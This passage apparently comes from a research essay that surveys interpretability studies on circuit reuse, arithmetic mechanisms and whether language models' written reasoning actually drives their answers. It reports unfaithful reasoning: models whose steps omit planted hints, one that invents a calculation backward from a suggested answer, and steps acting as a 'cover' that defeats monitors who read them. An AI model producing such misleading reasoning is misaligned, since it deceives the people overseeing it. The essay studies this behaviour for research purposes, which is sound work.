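*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2. In the first, the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the second, it has to give the colour of one object from a list. The tasks look different, but the researchers chose the second because both require picking the right item from several in the text. The model's circuits for the two tasks overlapped substantially. In preliminary work on tasks such as naming a country's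 capital, the researchers found almost no overlap with the first circuit. The overlap between the two main tasks looks like the kind of reuse that legibility requires, although the researchers examined only those two tasks closely.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from six tasks, including addition, and five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani built a circuit from the top 10% of components. They then identified the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. With one method of scoring components, this common set typically supplied about 89% of the components in an average example's circuit, so the models seemed to use much the same components across examples of the same task.

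However, the components were not specific to each task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. A second scoring method gave a difference of 5.4 points. Most of the overlap came from feedforward blocks, and a single block may perform computations for many tasks.

Removing a task's own individual neurons did much more damage to it than removing another task's. But for a typical task, only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit came from the common set. Whole blocks may therefore be too large to isolate an adder, and single neurons may be too small to describe one that works on every sum.

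The choice of method also mattered. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components found in both by the number found in either. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A comparison of a step-trained model with an answer-trained one should therefore use the same method and component size for both, and preferably be repeated with a second method.

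Li and Subramani also tracked circuits in a small model, OLMo-2-1B, during pretraining. The circuits were most consistent during the first 32 billion tokens and became less consistent afterwards. This was ordinary pretraining, not training on decompositions, but it suggests that circuits don't necessarily become more consistent as a model learns more.

### When a shared component has different functions

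A model can use the same attention head for different purposes in two tasks. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that both the facts a head responds to and the effect of its output on later components may change with the task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined heads whose output describes the task the model is doing. On average, two ways of prompting the same task had 73% of these heads in common, and the shared heads produced the same outputs. But heads shared by different tasks may often produce different outputs.

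Conversely, parts that seem separate can share a function. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied heads that make a model favour material from its prompt. Separate searches for different relations found different sets of heads, but the sets had some heads in common, and these worked across relations.

Overlap between circuits is therefore weak evidence of reuse. A better test would copy an adder's output from one task into another. For example, a researcher could copy the hidden sum from 5 + 2 into a run on (2 + 3) · 4. If both tasks represent sums in the same way and the multiplier uses that representation, the last digit of the answer should change from 0 to 8. The researcher would still need the removal test to show that the same weights produced both sums.

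*CircuitTree* (2026) provides more direct evidence that separately identified parts can work together. It merged 39 circuits, each found for a single task, into one network for transcribing syllables. The merged network reached 64.8% accuracy, close to the 66.0% from running the circuits independently, so the circuits interfered very little with one another. Together they could also do a harder task than any of them could alone. But people chose the 39 tasks and combined the circuits, so this doesn't show that the original network divided the harder task in the same way.

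A circuit that matches a person's expectations can also leave out much of what the network does. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, a 2026 study of small five-layer transformers, the task required two lookups, as in the two-stage circuits described earlier. A person designing a solution would need four units. A search for the circuit found those four and several others that seemed to provide extra routes to the answer. In one network, the full circuit was right about 92% of the time, but only 59% without the extra units.

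Researchers also cannot assume that a circuit found in one model will be the same in another. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared how models with about a billion parameters complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Both the important heads and the type of attention pattern that affected the answer differed from model to model.

### Whether one task keeps the same circuit

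If a model has a general adder, it should use much the same circuit for sums of different lengths. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) tested this in Gemma-2-2b, using all 64 pairings of number lengths from one to eight digits. For each pairing, Sun ranked the model's roughly 79,000 internal connections by how much they mattered to the answer, then compared the rankings.

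The combinations fell into about five groups, depending mainly on which number was longer and by how much. The model seemed to treat a long number plus a short one differently from the same sum with the order swapped. It got 70% of sums right when a six-digit number came first and a two-digit number second, but only 47% when the order was reversed. A person using the school method could follow the same procedure for both orders.

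The number of families depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as the same. Sun required a correlation of at least 0.6, but with a threshold of 0.4, all 64 combinations formed a single family, so the model probably has some common machinery for addition that it uses in different ways. The measure also cannot distinguish two different algorithms from two copies of the same one, because it compares connections rather than what they compute.

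Sun also compared prompts containing worked reasoning with prompts containing only answers. Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-2-9b had to judge whether statements about sport, such as one about a footballer scoring a touchdown, were plausible. In both models, circuits were more stable with the worked reasoning. This fits the idea that written steps help a model reuse its parts, but Sun calls the evidence preliminary. The comparison groups were random samples of the same task, not different subtasks, so the result mainly shows that the circuit varied less from sample to sample. The experiment also changed the prompt, not the training, and training on worked reasoning might have a different effect.

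### Attention heads behind written solutions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) looked for the attention heads that help a model when it writes out its steps. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 32 arithmetic word problems, using two prompts. One began with a worked example and the other with an example that gave only the answer.

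The researchers copied the outputs of attention heads from the run with written steps into the direct-answer run, just after the words "The answer is". Copying one head at a time had no meaningful effect. They then grouped the words of the written solution by part of speech, chose the three most influential heads for each group, and copied all these heads' outputs together. This moved the model's predictions much closer to those it made after writing its steps. Copying outputs from a different problem had a similar but smaller effect, so the outputs contained more than the numbers and names in one problem.

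Next, they removed the heads by setting their outputs to zero.

| Heads removed | Accuracy with written steps | Accuracy with direct answers | Accuracy on bare equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| Heads chosen by patching | 0% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Randomly chosen heads | 37.5% | 15.6% | 34.4% |

The heads clearly matter for writing solutions, but they also matter for bare equations such as "14 + 312 =", so they are not a separate module for step-by-step reasoning. When the model answered directly, removing them made it miss only one more problem out of 32 than removing random heads did.

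Some of the damage to written solutions had little to do with arithmetic. Without these heads, the model sometimes failed to write "The answer is" or confused the new problem with the example. Dura and colleagues conclude that the heads support several overlapping functions, and say they cannot yet tell which heads set up the problem and which do the calculation. The experiment shows that this model's reasoning depends on many heads acting together. Because it varied only the prompt, it does not show whether training on human steps would divide the work more cleanly.

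### Error patterns in the computational graph

If a model used the same parts for the same subtask everywhere, its mistakes might look similar across tasks. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to recognise faulty steps from the internal computation of Llama 3.1 8B in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They replaced the model's feedforward blocks with transcoders, which are trained to reproduce the blocks' outputs using a few active features that people may be able to interpret. For each written step, they drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the output.

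A classifier then learned to distinguish correct steps from wrong ones using properties of the graph, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected. On synthetic arithmetic problems, it rated a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best of the simpler methods. On the GSM8K word problems, the classifier reached 70% and the best simpler method 63%.

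But a classifier trained on the arithmetic problems reached only 57% on GSM8K, where guessing would give 50%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different kinds of reasoning leave different patterns. A detector built to monitor a model on one kind of task may therefore not work on another.

The result is only weak evidence against a shared adder. Many errors on word problems may come from misunderstanding the question rather than adding incorrectly. The graph properties could also change with the wording around a sum, even if the same weights did the addition. A better comparison would use the same incorrect sum in both settings.

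In one problem, a feature did have a legible function. When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. The researchers found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. The study examined a finished model, so it is unclear whether any training on worked solutions helped to produce that feature.

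### Turning small transformers into programs

The strongest evidence that ordinary training can produce a legible network comes from small transformers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated trained networks into RASP, a programming language whose main operations correspond to a transformer's attention and feedforward networks.

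The first translation reproduces the network's computation exactly, as long as layer normalisation, a standard operation in the network, can be replaced by a simpler linear one. But the resulting program is usually far too long to read. The researchers therefore removed lines that had little effect on the output and replaced complicated operations with simple ones where they could. They counted the result as a success if the program's predictions matched the network's on at least 90% of inputs.

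For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the first program had more than 16 million lines and the final one had three. The three-line program counts how often each character appears and uses those counts as the scores for the answer. The program for copying a string without repeated characters first records which character comes before each position. To choose the next character, it finds where the current one appeared in the original and takes the character after it.

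Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs up to 50 tokens long and tested them on longer ones, up to 150. On eight of the algorithmic tasks, some networks handled the longer inputs, and the researchers could turn these networks into short programs. They could not do this with the networks that failed on longer inputs. On a set of artificial languages, they produced programs for nine of the 14 languages where a network handled longer inputs, and for none of the three where it did not.

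A network that has found a general rule therefore seems more likely to be legible than one that relies on many special cases, but it may still not follow the method a person expects. For one copying task, Huang and colleagues found two different programs in different networks. One program used a feedforward network to track groups of three characters, while the other used only attention.

Training on human steps might make a network's individual passes easier to turn into a program, if the steps lead it to learn a general rule. Nye and colleagues found that models trained to write out addition could handle longer sums than models trained only on answers. Huang and colleagues did not compare networks trained with and without steps, but a researcher could use their method to do so. The researcher could train one network of each kind on (a + b) · c, then check which produces the shorter program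 and whether either program has a line that adds a and b. So far Huang and colleagues' method has worked only on small networks trained for a single task, and they leave its use on language models to future work.

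## Checking for routes around the written steps

Even a network with an identifiable adder may get some of its answers without using it. The removal test for a bypass also works on written steps. Once a model has written "2 + 3 = 5, 5 × 4 = 20", the sum is in the text as well as in the hidden states. A researcher can block every later position from attending to the written steps while leaving the 2, 3 and 4 in the question visible. If the model still answers 0, it has a route from question to answer that bypasses the written steps.

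That result shows what the network can do, but not necessarily what it normally does, because the answer could come from a backup that only takes over when other components are removed. For this reason, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, traced parallel routes without switching any of them off. A convincing case for a bypass uses both tracing, to find which routes are active, and removal, to find which ones the answer needs.

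### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models from 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. They then traced which internal features led to its answer, 95.

Two routes ran in parallel. One used only the last digits. In it, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" promoted answers ending in 5. The other used rough sizes, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two routes together gave the right answer without a separate step to carry the 1.

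The researchers tested this account by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for a last digit of 6, the size estimate stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98. The last digit of 9 + 9 is also 8, as if the model had added the remaining digit to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a last digit of 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91, so the account is probably broadly right but incomplete.

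When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method: 6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1, then 3, 5 and 1 make 9. This explanation is a human decomposition, which the model presumably learned from the many explanations of addition in its training text. But it learned to add by acquiring whatever features helped it predict the right number. Learning to describe the schoolbook method evidently did not make the model add that way.

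However, the model gave "95" before it wrote any explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer, and there was no written intermediate result to bypass. If the model had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", later passes could have read the 15 and the 1, and the answer might well have depended on them. The case shows that a model can be wrong about its own method, but not that it ignores steps it has written.

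In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classify the case as a "latent shortcut", which makes an explanation incomplete. They call such explanations "lossy, not false", because written steps can omit part of a computation and still affect the answer. That description seems fair for steps written before an answer, but too generous here, because the model described a carry that the trace did not contain.

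The hidden method is still fairly legible, although it isn't the one people teach. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text with no plus sign, for example where the model predicted the year of a journal's 36th volume from a start date around 1959. Replacing it with a feature for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as a person would expect. When the model completed (4 + 5) * 3 with 27, the trace suggested that it first found 9 and then used it in the multiplication. So the model may follow the human steps from one operation to the next while using a different method within each one. Whether it passes a test for human steps can therefore depend on how small those steps are.

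### Arithmetic by many small rules

Other models had already been found to mix rough and exact rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how models from the Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J families answer problems such as 226 − 68 with a single token. In the middle and later layers of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on these problems. They could match 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the numbers is even, or when the two numbers are the same. No single rule picks out the answer, 158, but many of them each raise its score a little, so it ends up with the highest score.

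Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems where that rule applied. The models still got most of these problems right because other rules also favoured the correct answer. When the researchers removed neurons for several relevant rules at once, 25 neurons per layer were enough to bring Pythia's accuracy close to zero. So if a model gives the same answer after losing one component, other components may also have supported that answer.

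Nikankin and colleagues cautioned that their models read a number such as 226 as one token, whereas the school method works on separate digits. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) compared models of this kind with models that read each digit separately. In both, they found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and could change a chosen digit of the answer by intervening on the matching group. This is closer to the columns children learn than a loose collection of rules would be. But the groups work independently, and the school method requires carrying from one column to the next.

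In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. A small set of neurons served all three formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The copied activity comes from layers where a probe can already decode the answer, so the patch may deliver a finished answer rather than repair a calculation. Even so, this is better evidence of reuse than a comparison of different sums in different settings. The study doesn't test a newer generation of models, since one of the three is the model that Nikankin and colleagues mainly studied and the others are smaller relatives.

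Small rules can also produce systematic mistakes. Pan and colleagues describe a study where models treated operations as if their order didn't matter, even those like subtraction where it does. This worked while the problems followed a fixed template, but performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the statements.

If a model writes "226 − 68 = 158" and uses the 158 in its next step, its text accurately shows how the two steps are connected but leaves out the many small rules the model used to subtract.

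### Two sources for the same word

Dutta and colleagues examined Llama 2 7B while it wrote out its steps for solving puzzles about invented creatures, such as "Tumpuses are bright. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus. Is Max bright?" They divided the written reasoning into ten subtasks, each involving choosing what to consider next, copying a statement or drawing an inference. For each subtask, they found the attention heads that contributed the right word and traced where those heads got it.

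Some heads took the word from the model's own written steps and others from the question, so step-by-step and direct routes were active at once. A few took it from worked examples earlier in the prompt, where the same invented word had a different role, so those heads reached the right word without following the puzzle's logic. The mix varied by subtask. Inferences such as "Max is a tumpus" drew on the earlier written steps, while copying relied more on the question.

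The direct routes may not have bypassed the reasoning. The word "tumpus" appears in the question and again when the model copies "Lempuses are tumpuses" into its answer. A head that takes the word from the question may be attending to the original of a line the model has just copied, and the written steps may have determined which line that was. To find out, a researcher would have to block the written steps and see whether the head still attended to the right line. The study also covered only one kind of puzzle and an old model, Llama 2.

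A correct answer after a wrong step is a clearer sign of a second route. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a right triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to find the perimeter, without mentioning the change. The model could not have got 13 from the written 16, so it must have got it some other way. But the wrong step may still have mattered, because in writing it the model established that it needed the longest side to find the perimeter.

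### Shortcuts in questions with two lookups

A model may be able to answer factual questions without the reasoning. Suppose someone asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A person would find the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. A model could give the same answer because her name often appears near "United States" in its training text, or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries.

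Early evidence that ordinary language models follow a stepwise route was mixed. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) found that, given "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", models showed clear signs of recalling Stevie Wonder but only moderate signs of using his name to find his mother. Larger models were better at the first lookup but not the second.

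Later that year, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test that makes shortcuts much harder to use. They kept only questions whose starting name and answer never appeared together in a collection of about 4.8 billion documents. They also excluded questions whose answers a model might guess without seeing the name. They estimated that 85% of the questions in an earlier test set were open to shortcuts.

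They gave the new test to 41 models and counted only questions where a model knew both facts separately. Without written steps, the best models answered about 80% correctly when the intermediate result was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. With written steps, they did much better and the type of intermediate result mattered less. The intermediate result could be read from the hidden states more often for question types that models answered well. Pan and colleagues report that removing shortcuts reduced performance by nearly a factor of three.

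Shortcuts also make a model harder to correct. If a developer changes a stored fact, the answers to two-step questions that depend on it should change too. Pan and colleagues describe neurons that link the first entity directly to the last, and such a link can preserve the old answer after the edit.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on longer chains, using questions with up to four lookups. They copied hidden states into a separate prompt and used the model's continuation to see which entities those states contained. If a model does its lookups in order, the first intermediate entity should become readable in an earlier layer than the final answer. This held for two lookups. But for four lookups in Llama 3, the final answer was readable at the end of the question from layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate entity was readable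 at the subject's position only from layer 5.6.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the model recalls likely answers early, as a kind of intuition, and that later layers select among them. When they corrupted hidden states, this early recall affected the answer more in the weaker model and on longer questions. The comparison of layers is less conclusive because the two readings come from different positions. The questions also concern real people and places, so some early answers may be shortcuts based on names that often occur together.

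Some models can do very little of this reasoning without writing out the steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt listed three people's birth years and which other people were born in the same years, and the models had to give the birth year of one of those other people. Even the largest models did not reliably beat random guessing.

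If a model can't do a task internally but succeeds after writing a step, as with 32-bit parity, it is probably using that step. This inference works best for small models. The newest models need a direct test of whether they bypass the step.

### Correct answers recovered from failed reasoning

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (April 2026), Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas looked for a correct solution inside models that had written a wrong one. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the GSM8K word problems twice, once asking for steps and once asking for only the final number. Llama got 84.6% right with steps and 8.7% without. They then copied one hidden state at a time from the run with steps into the last position of the prompt that asked for only the number, and let the model continue.

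At least one copied state led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen, including nearly all the problems where the written steps had failed. In one of these, Imma has three cats and feeds each one 60 grams twice a day, and the question is how long 720 grams will last. Llama's written solution left out the multiplication by three and gave 6 days. When the researchers copied the hidden state from the word "need" in that solution, Llama worked through the problem again and got 2 days.

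In the headline figures, a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The researchers tried every token of the written solution at about half the layers, so a 200-token solution in Llama gives around 3,200 attempts. In a control on 100 problems, they put random vectors of the same size in place of the states that had worked, and the model still got the right answer 20.7% of the time. Since these problems averaged about 650 successful attempts each, random vectors would probably have solved many of them at least once.

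The successful patches also rarely produced an answer directly. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when a patch made it write full steps again, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a number, barely more than the 8.7% without any patch. States from verbs worked more often than states from the results of calculations, and states from early in the solution worked more often than later ones. One would expect the opposite if the states contained the finished answer. It seems more likely that many patches overrode the instruction not to show steps and gave the model a second try.

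A useful comparison would be to sample several hundred ordinary written solutions to each problem and count how often at least one is correct. If that figure were also close to 99%, the patching result would show little more than that repeated attempts help. The study provides better evidence that a model's hidden states differ when its reasoning goes wrong. A randomly chosen problem with correct written steps had an 82% chance of having a higher share of successful patches than one with incorrect steps. This suggests that failed solutions contain less usable information about the problem, and gives little reason to think the model had the right answer internally while writing something else.

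### What a second route proves

For the written steps to be merely for show, a parallel route must produce the model's whole answer in ordinary runs, and the steps must have no effect on that answer. Finding a parallel route does not by itself show that either condition holds.

The two routes in the addition case do not meet this standard. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other determines that its last digit is 5. The model needs both results to get the answer, so the routes are parallel parts of one method rather than alternatives to each other.

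Covers do occur. Barez and colleagues describe a case where a prompt suggested that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4, and the model worked backwards from the 4 to invent a calculation that would lead to it. But a second route that does produce a complete answer could have other functions:

- It could be redundant. Training rewards correct answers, and two routes that usually agree make errors less likely than one.
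- It could act as a check. A rough estimate can reveal that a written product is far too large, even though the estimate is too imprecise to replace it.
- It could be a fast route for easy items. A model may recall 2 × 3 directly and rely on its written steps for 347 × 862.

Removal and conflict tests can show whether the model gets its answer through the written steps, through a direct route from the question, or through both. For the model that wrote "2 + 3 = 5, 5 × 4 = 20", the researcher first blocks the written steps and leaves the question visible, then restores the steps and blocks the direct route. In a third run, both routes stay open but lead to different answers. The researcher replaces the hidden states at the written steps with those from a run on 5, 2 and 4, where the sum is 7, the product is 28 and the answer is 8, while the direct route still leads to 0.

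| Role of the direct route | Written steps blocked | Direct route blocked | Steps lead to 8, direct route to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the answer, with the steps as a cover | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| Redundant copy | Right | Right | 8 or 0, depending on which route is stronger |
| Check on the steps | Usually wrong | Right, unless the steps contain an error | 8 with lower probability, or a written correction |
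| Fast route for easy items | Right on easy items, wrong on hard ones | Hard items unaffected | 0 on easy items, 8 on hard ones |

The third run matters most because networks compensate for damage. If the written steps don't normally produce the answer and the researcher blocks the direct route, the model may use the steps instead and still answer correctly, which would look like redundancy. In the third run, the two routes conflict but both are intact, so the network has less to compensate for.

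The researcher should also repeat the tests on problems of different difficulty, and on some where the model made its own mistake. If all the problems are easy, a fast route that the model uses only on easy problems looks the same as written steps that are always a cover for some other computation. Mistakes are needed because a route that checks the written steps has nothing to correct when they are right, so blocking it would appear to have no effect.

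The existing results fit different rows of the table. The small rules that Nikankin and colleagues found are partly redundant, although they all belong to a single calculation. Silent corrections are consistent with a check, but they would also occur if a redundant route happened to outweigh a faulty step. Liu and colleagues found that direct recall mattered more on longer questions, which counts against the idea that it is only for easy items. For factual questions, whether a shortcut is available probably depends more on which names appear together in the training text than on the number of lookups.

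The difference matters to someone who monitors a model by reading its steps. If the direct route is a check, the answer still comes mostly from the steps, so a reader who follows them will usually understand how the model reached it. If the direct route is a redundant copy, the steps describe one working route, but correcting a mistake in them may not change what the model does. If the steps are a cover, a reader learns nothing from them about how the model reached its answer.

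## Testing whether the answer depends on the written steps

Researchers can also test whether a model uses its written steps by changing them and checking whether the answer changes. This doesn't require access to hidden states, so it works on larger models than most of the methods described so far.

The first results came from two papers in 2023. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael et al.) put misleading cues in the prompt and checked whether the written steps mentioned them. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al.) edited the steps themselves.

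### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the steps

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 written solutions to each question, most three to six sentences long.

In their simplest test, they cut a solution short and asked the model for its answer immediately. The steps changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The science result is harder to interpret because the model already got 82% to 96% of those questions right without any steps. If it would reach the same answer either way, cutting the steps can't show whether it uses them when it has them.

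Inserting an error is more informative, because the text and the question then lead to different answers. In one problem, 30% of an imaginary people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the people own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written steps and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The correct figure was still in the question, but the model used the altered one. Across the eight sets, this test ranked the tasks in almost the same order as cutting did.

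The researchers ran two further tests to find out why steps help. To check whether the model was hiding useful information in its choice of words or punctuation, they had another model, which couldn't see the question, reword the beginning of each solution. Accuracy barely changed. They also replaced the steps with rows of dots, to check whether steps help only because each extra token brings another forward pass. Accuracy did not rise above its level without steps, and on some tasks it fell slightly.

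| Change | If the result changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the steps short | The missing steps affected the answer | The model may ignore them, or have a second route to the same answer |
| Insert an error | The answer depends on that step | The model may ignore the step, or correct the error |
| Reword the steps | The wording mattered, or the new version lost some content | The exact wording was not what helped |
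| Replace the steps with dots | The content of the steps mattered | Extra passes were enough, or the model didn't need steps |
| Plant a hint in the prompt | The hint affected the answer, so the steps are incomplete if they omit it | The test says nothing about the steps |

How much the answers depended on the written steps had little to do with how much the steps improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the answers depended on the steps more than they did in any other question set except algebra.

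Model size mattered more. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing steps more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. The researchers also tried addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers. Larger models depended less on their steps, and all models depended on them more when there were more numbers to add. This fits the argument from depth. It also means we can learn little about a current model from a 2023 result on the same questions, which are probably much easier for it.

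### Hints that the steps leave out

Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions where the correct option was always in the same position. The models often picked that position for new questions, even when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by up to 36% and that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

Reasoning models mention such influences more often, but far from always. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite a 2025 study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1's rates in the two studies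 differ by 20 points, so the rate depends on the hints as well as the model. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the rates may not hold for their successors.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) points out that if a hint changes the answer and the written steps don't mention it, the steps have left out a cause but may still have affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava used three kinds of hint: a sentence saying a Stanford professor favoured an option, an answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. In three small models, at least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted option came with steps that didn't mention the hint. But when the researchers replaced those steps with an ellipsis, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one.

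They then measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the steps. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the steps the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with a hint and the steps the model writes after seeing it. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are the averages over all questions of

$$\text{direct} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

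Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 without the hint or the steps it produced. If adding only the hint raises this to 0.3, the direct effect is 0.2. If adding only the hinted steps raises it to 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.4, so the hint has more influence through the steps than directly. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three models, even though the steps never mentioned a professor. The metadata hint acted mostly directly, while the black squares acted mostly through the steps.

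The pattern was less uniform in larger models. In Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the steps written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many steps omit a hint only because they are a condensed account. When they sampled 16 solutions per question from one of the small models, at least one solution mentioned the professor for about 90% of questions. I find this less convincing, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its solutions would also reach about 90% over 16 independent attempts, and a person monitoring a model normally reads one solution. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra samples hardly helped with the other hints. The counts are also rough, because the language model that judged whether a solution mentioned the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. The ellipsis result is more reliable,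 since it held when the researchers kept only solutions that contained none of the hint's words.

### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Splitting a question into subquestions can make a model's answer depend more on the reasoning it writes. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of prompting an assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3.

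One of the questions was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With ordinary written steps, the model reasons in free text and then answers. In the second method, the model writes subquestions, such as when each band formed, and answers them (1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore) in one continuous text. In the third, factored decomposition, the model first lists the subquestions. The software then sends each one to the model in a new prompt that contains nothing about the original question. If a subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model inserts that answer before the software sends the subquestion. Finally, the model receives a prompt with the original question and all the subanswers, and chooses an option.

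The researchers tested each method on 1,200 questions from four datasets. The model learned each format from 14 example questions in its prompt, with reasoning that people had selected or edited.

| | Ordinary steps | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted error | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
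| Sensitivity to cutting the steps short (higher means more dependence) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate contexts made the answer depend much more on the steps, but lowered accuracy. With examples but no reasoning, the model answered 79.7% of questions correctly. Ordinary steps raised that by 6.3 points, and factored decomposition raised it by only a third as much. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, then asked it again and still got no useful answer.

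All three columns come from the same network, but they differ in the information each forward pass can reach. When the model answers "When was the band The Shins formed?" in a new prompt, the user's suggestion is not in its input, so no attention head can use it. The software therefore blocks a shortcut that the weights could otherwise use. The block is incomplete because the last prompt includes the original question again, and the network can still answer it directly without using the written steps.

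The middle column shows that the format alone has a different effect. Writing subquestions in one context tripled the effect of an inserted error, but it also made the model more likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion. Following the text and resisting hidden influences are therefore separate properties, and a decomposition can improve one while making the other worse. Radhakrishnan and colleagues averaged the two into a single faithfulness score, which hides the difference.

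The study changed the models' prompts but not their training. The researchers thought that training a model to decompose questions might reduce the loss of accuracy, but they did not know whether it would.

### Training a model to answer from its steps alone

One way to keep a network from ignoring its steps is to hide the question when it answers. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained models like this. The model reads the question and writes its steps, and then has to give the answer from the steps alone. With $p_\theta$ for the model in training and $p_0$ for a frozen copy of the original, which writes its own steps $c_0$, the reward for a right answer $y$ is

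$$R = \ln p_\theta(y \mid c) - \ln p_0(y \mid c_0)$$

If the trained model's steps give the right answer a probability of 0.8 and the original model's steps give it 0.2, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. For each question, the model writes several sets of steps, and training makes the more useful ones more likely. Training also improves the model's ability to answer from the steps. A penalty keeps the text close to what the original model would write.

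| Test set | Before training | Question visible when answering | Steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long sums | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| GSM8K word problems | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| SVAMP word problems | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
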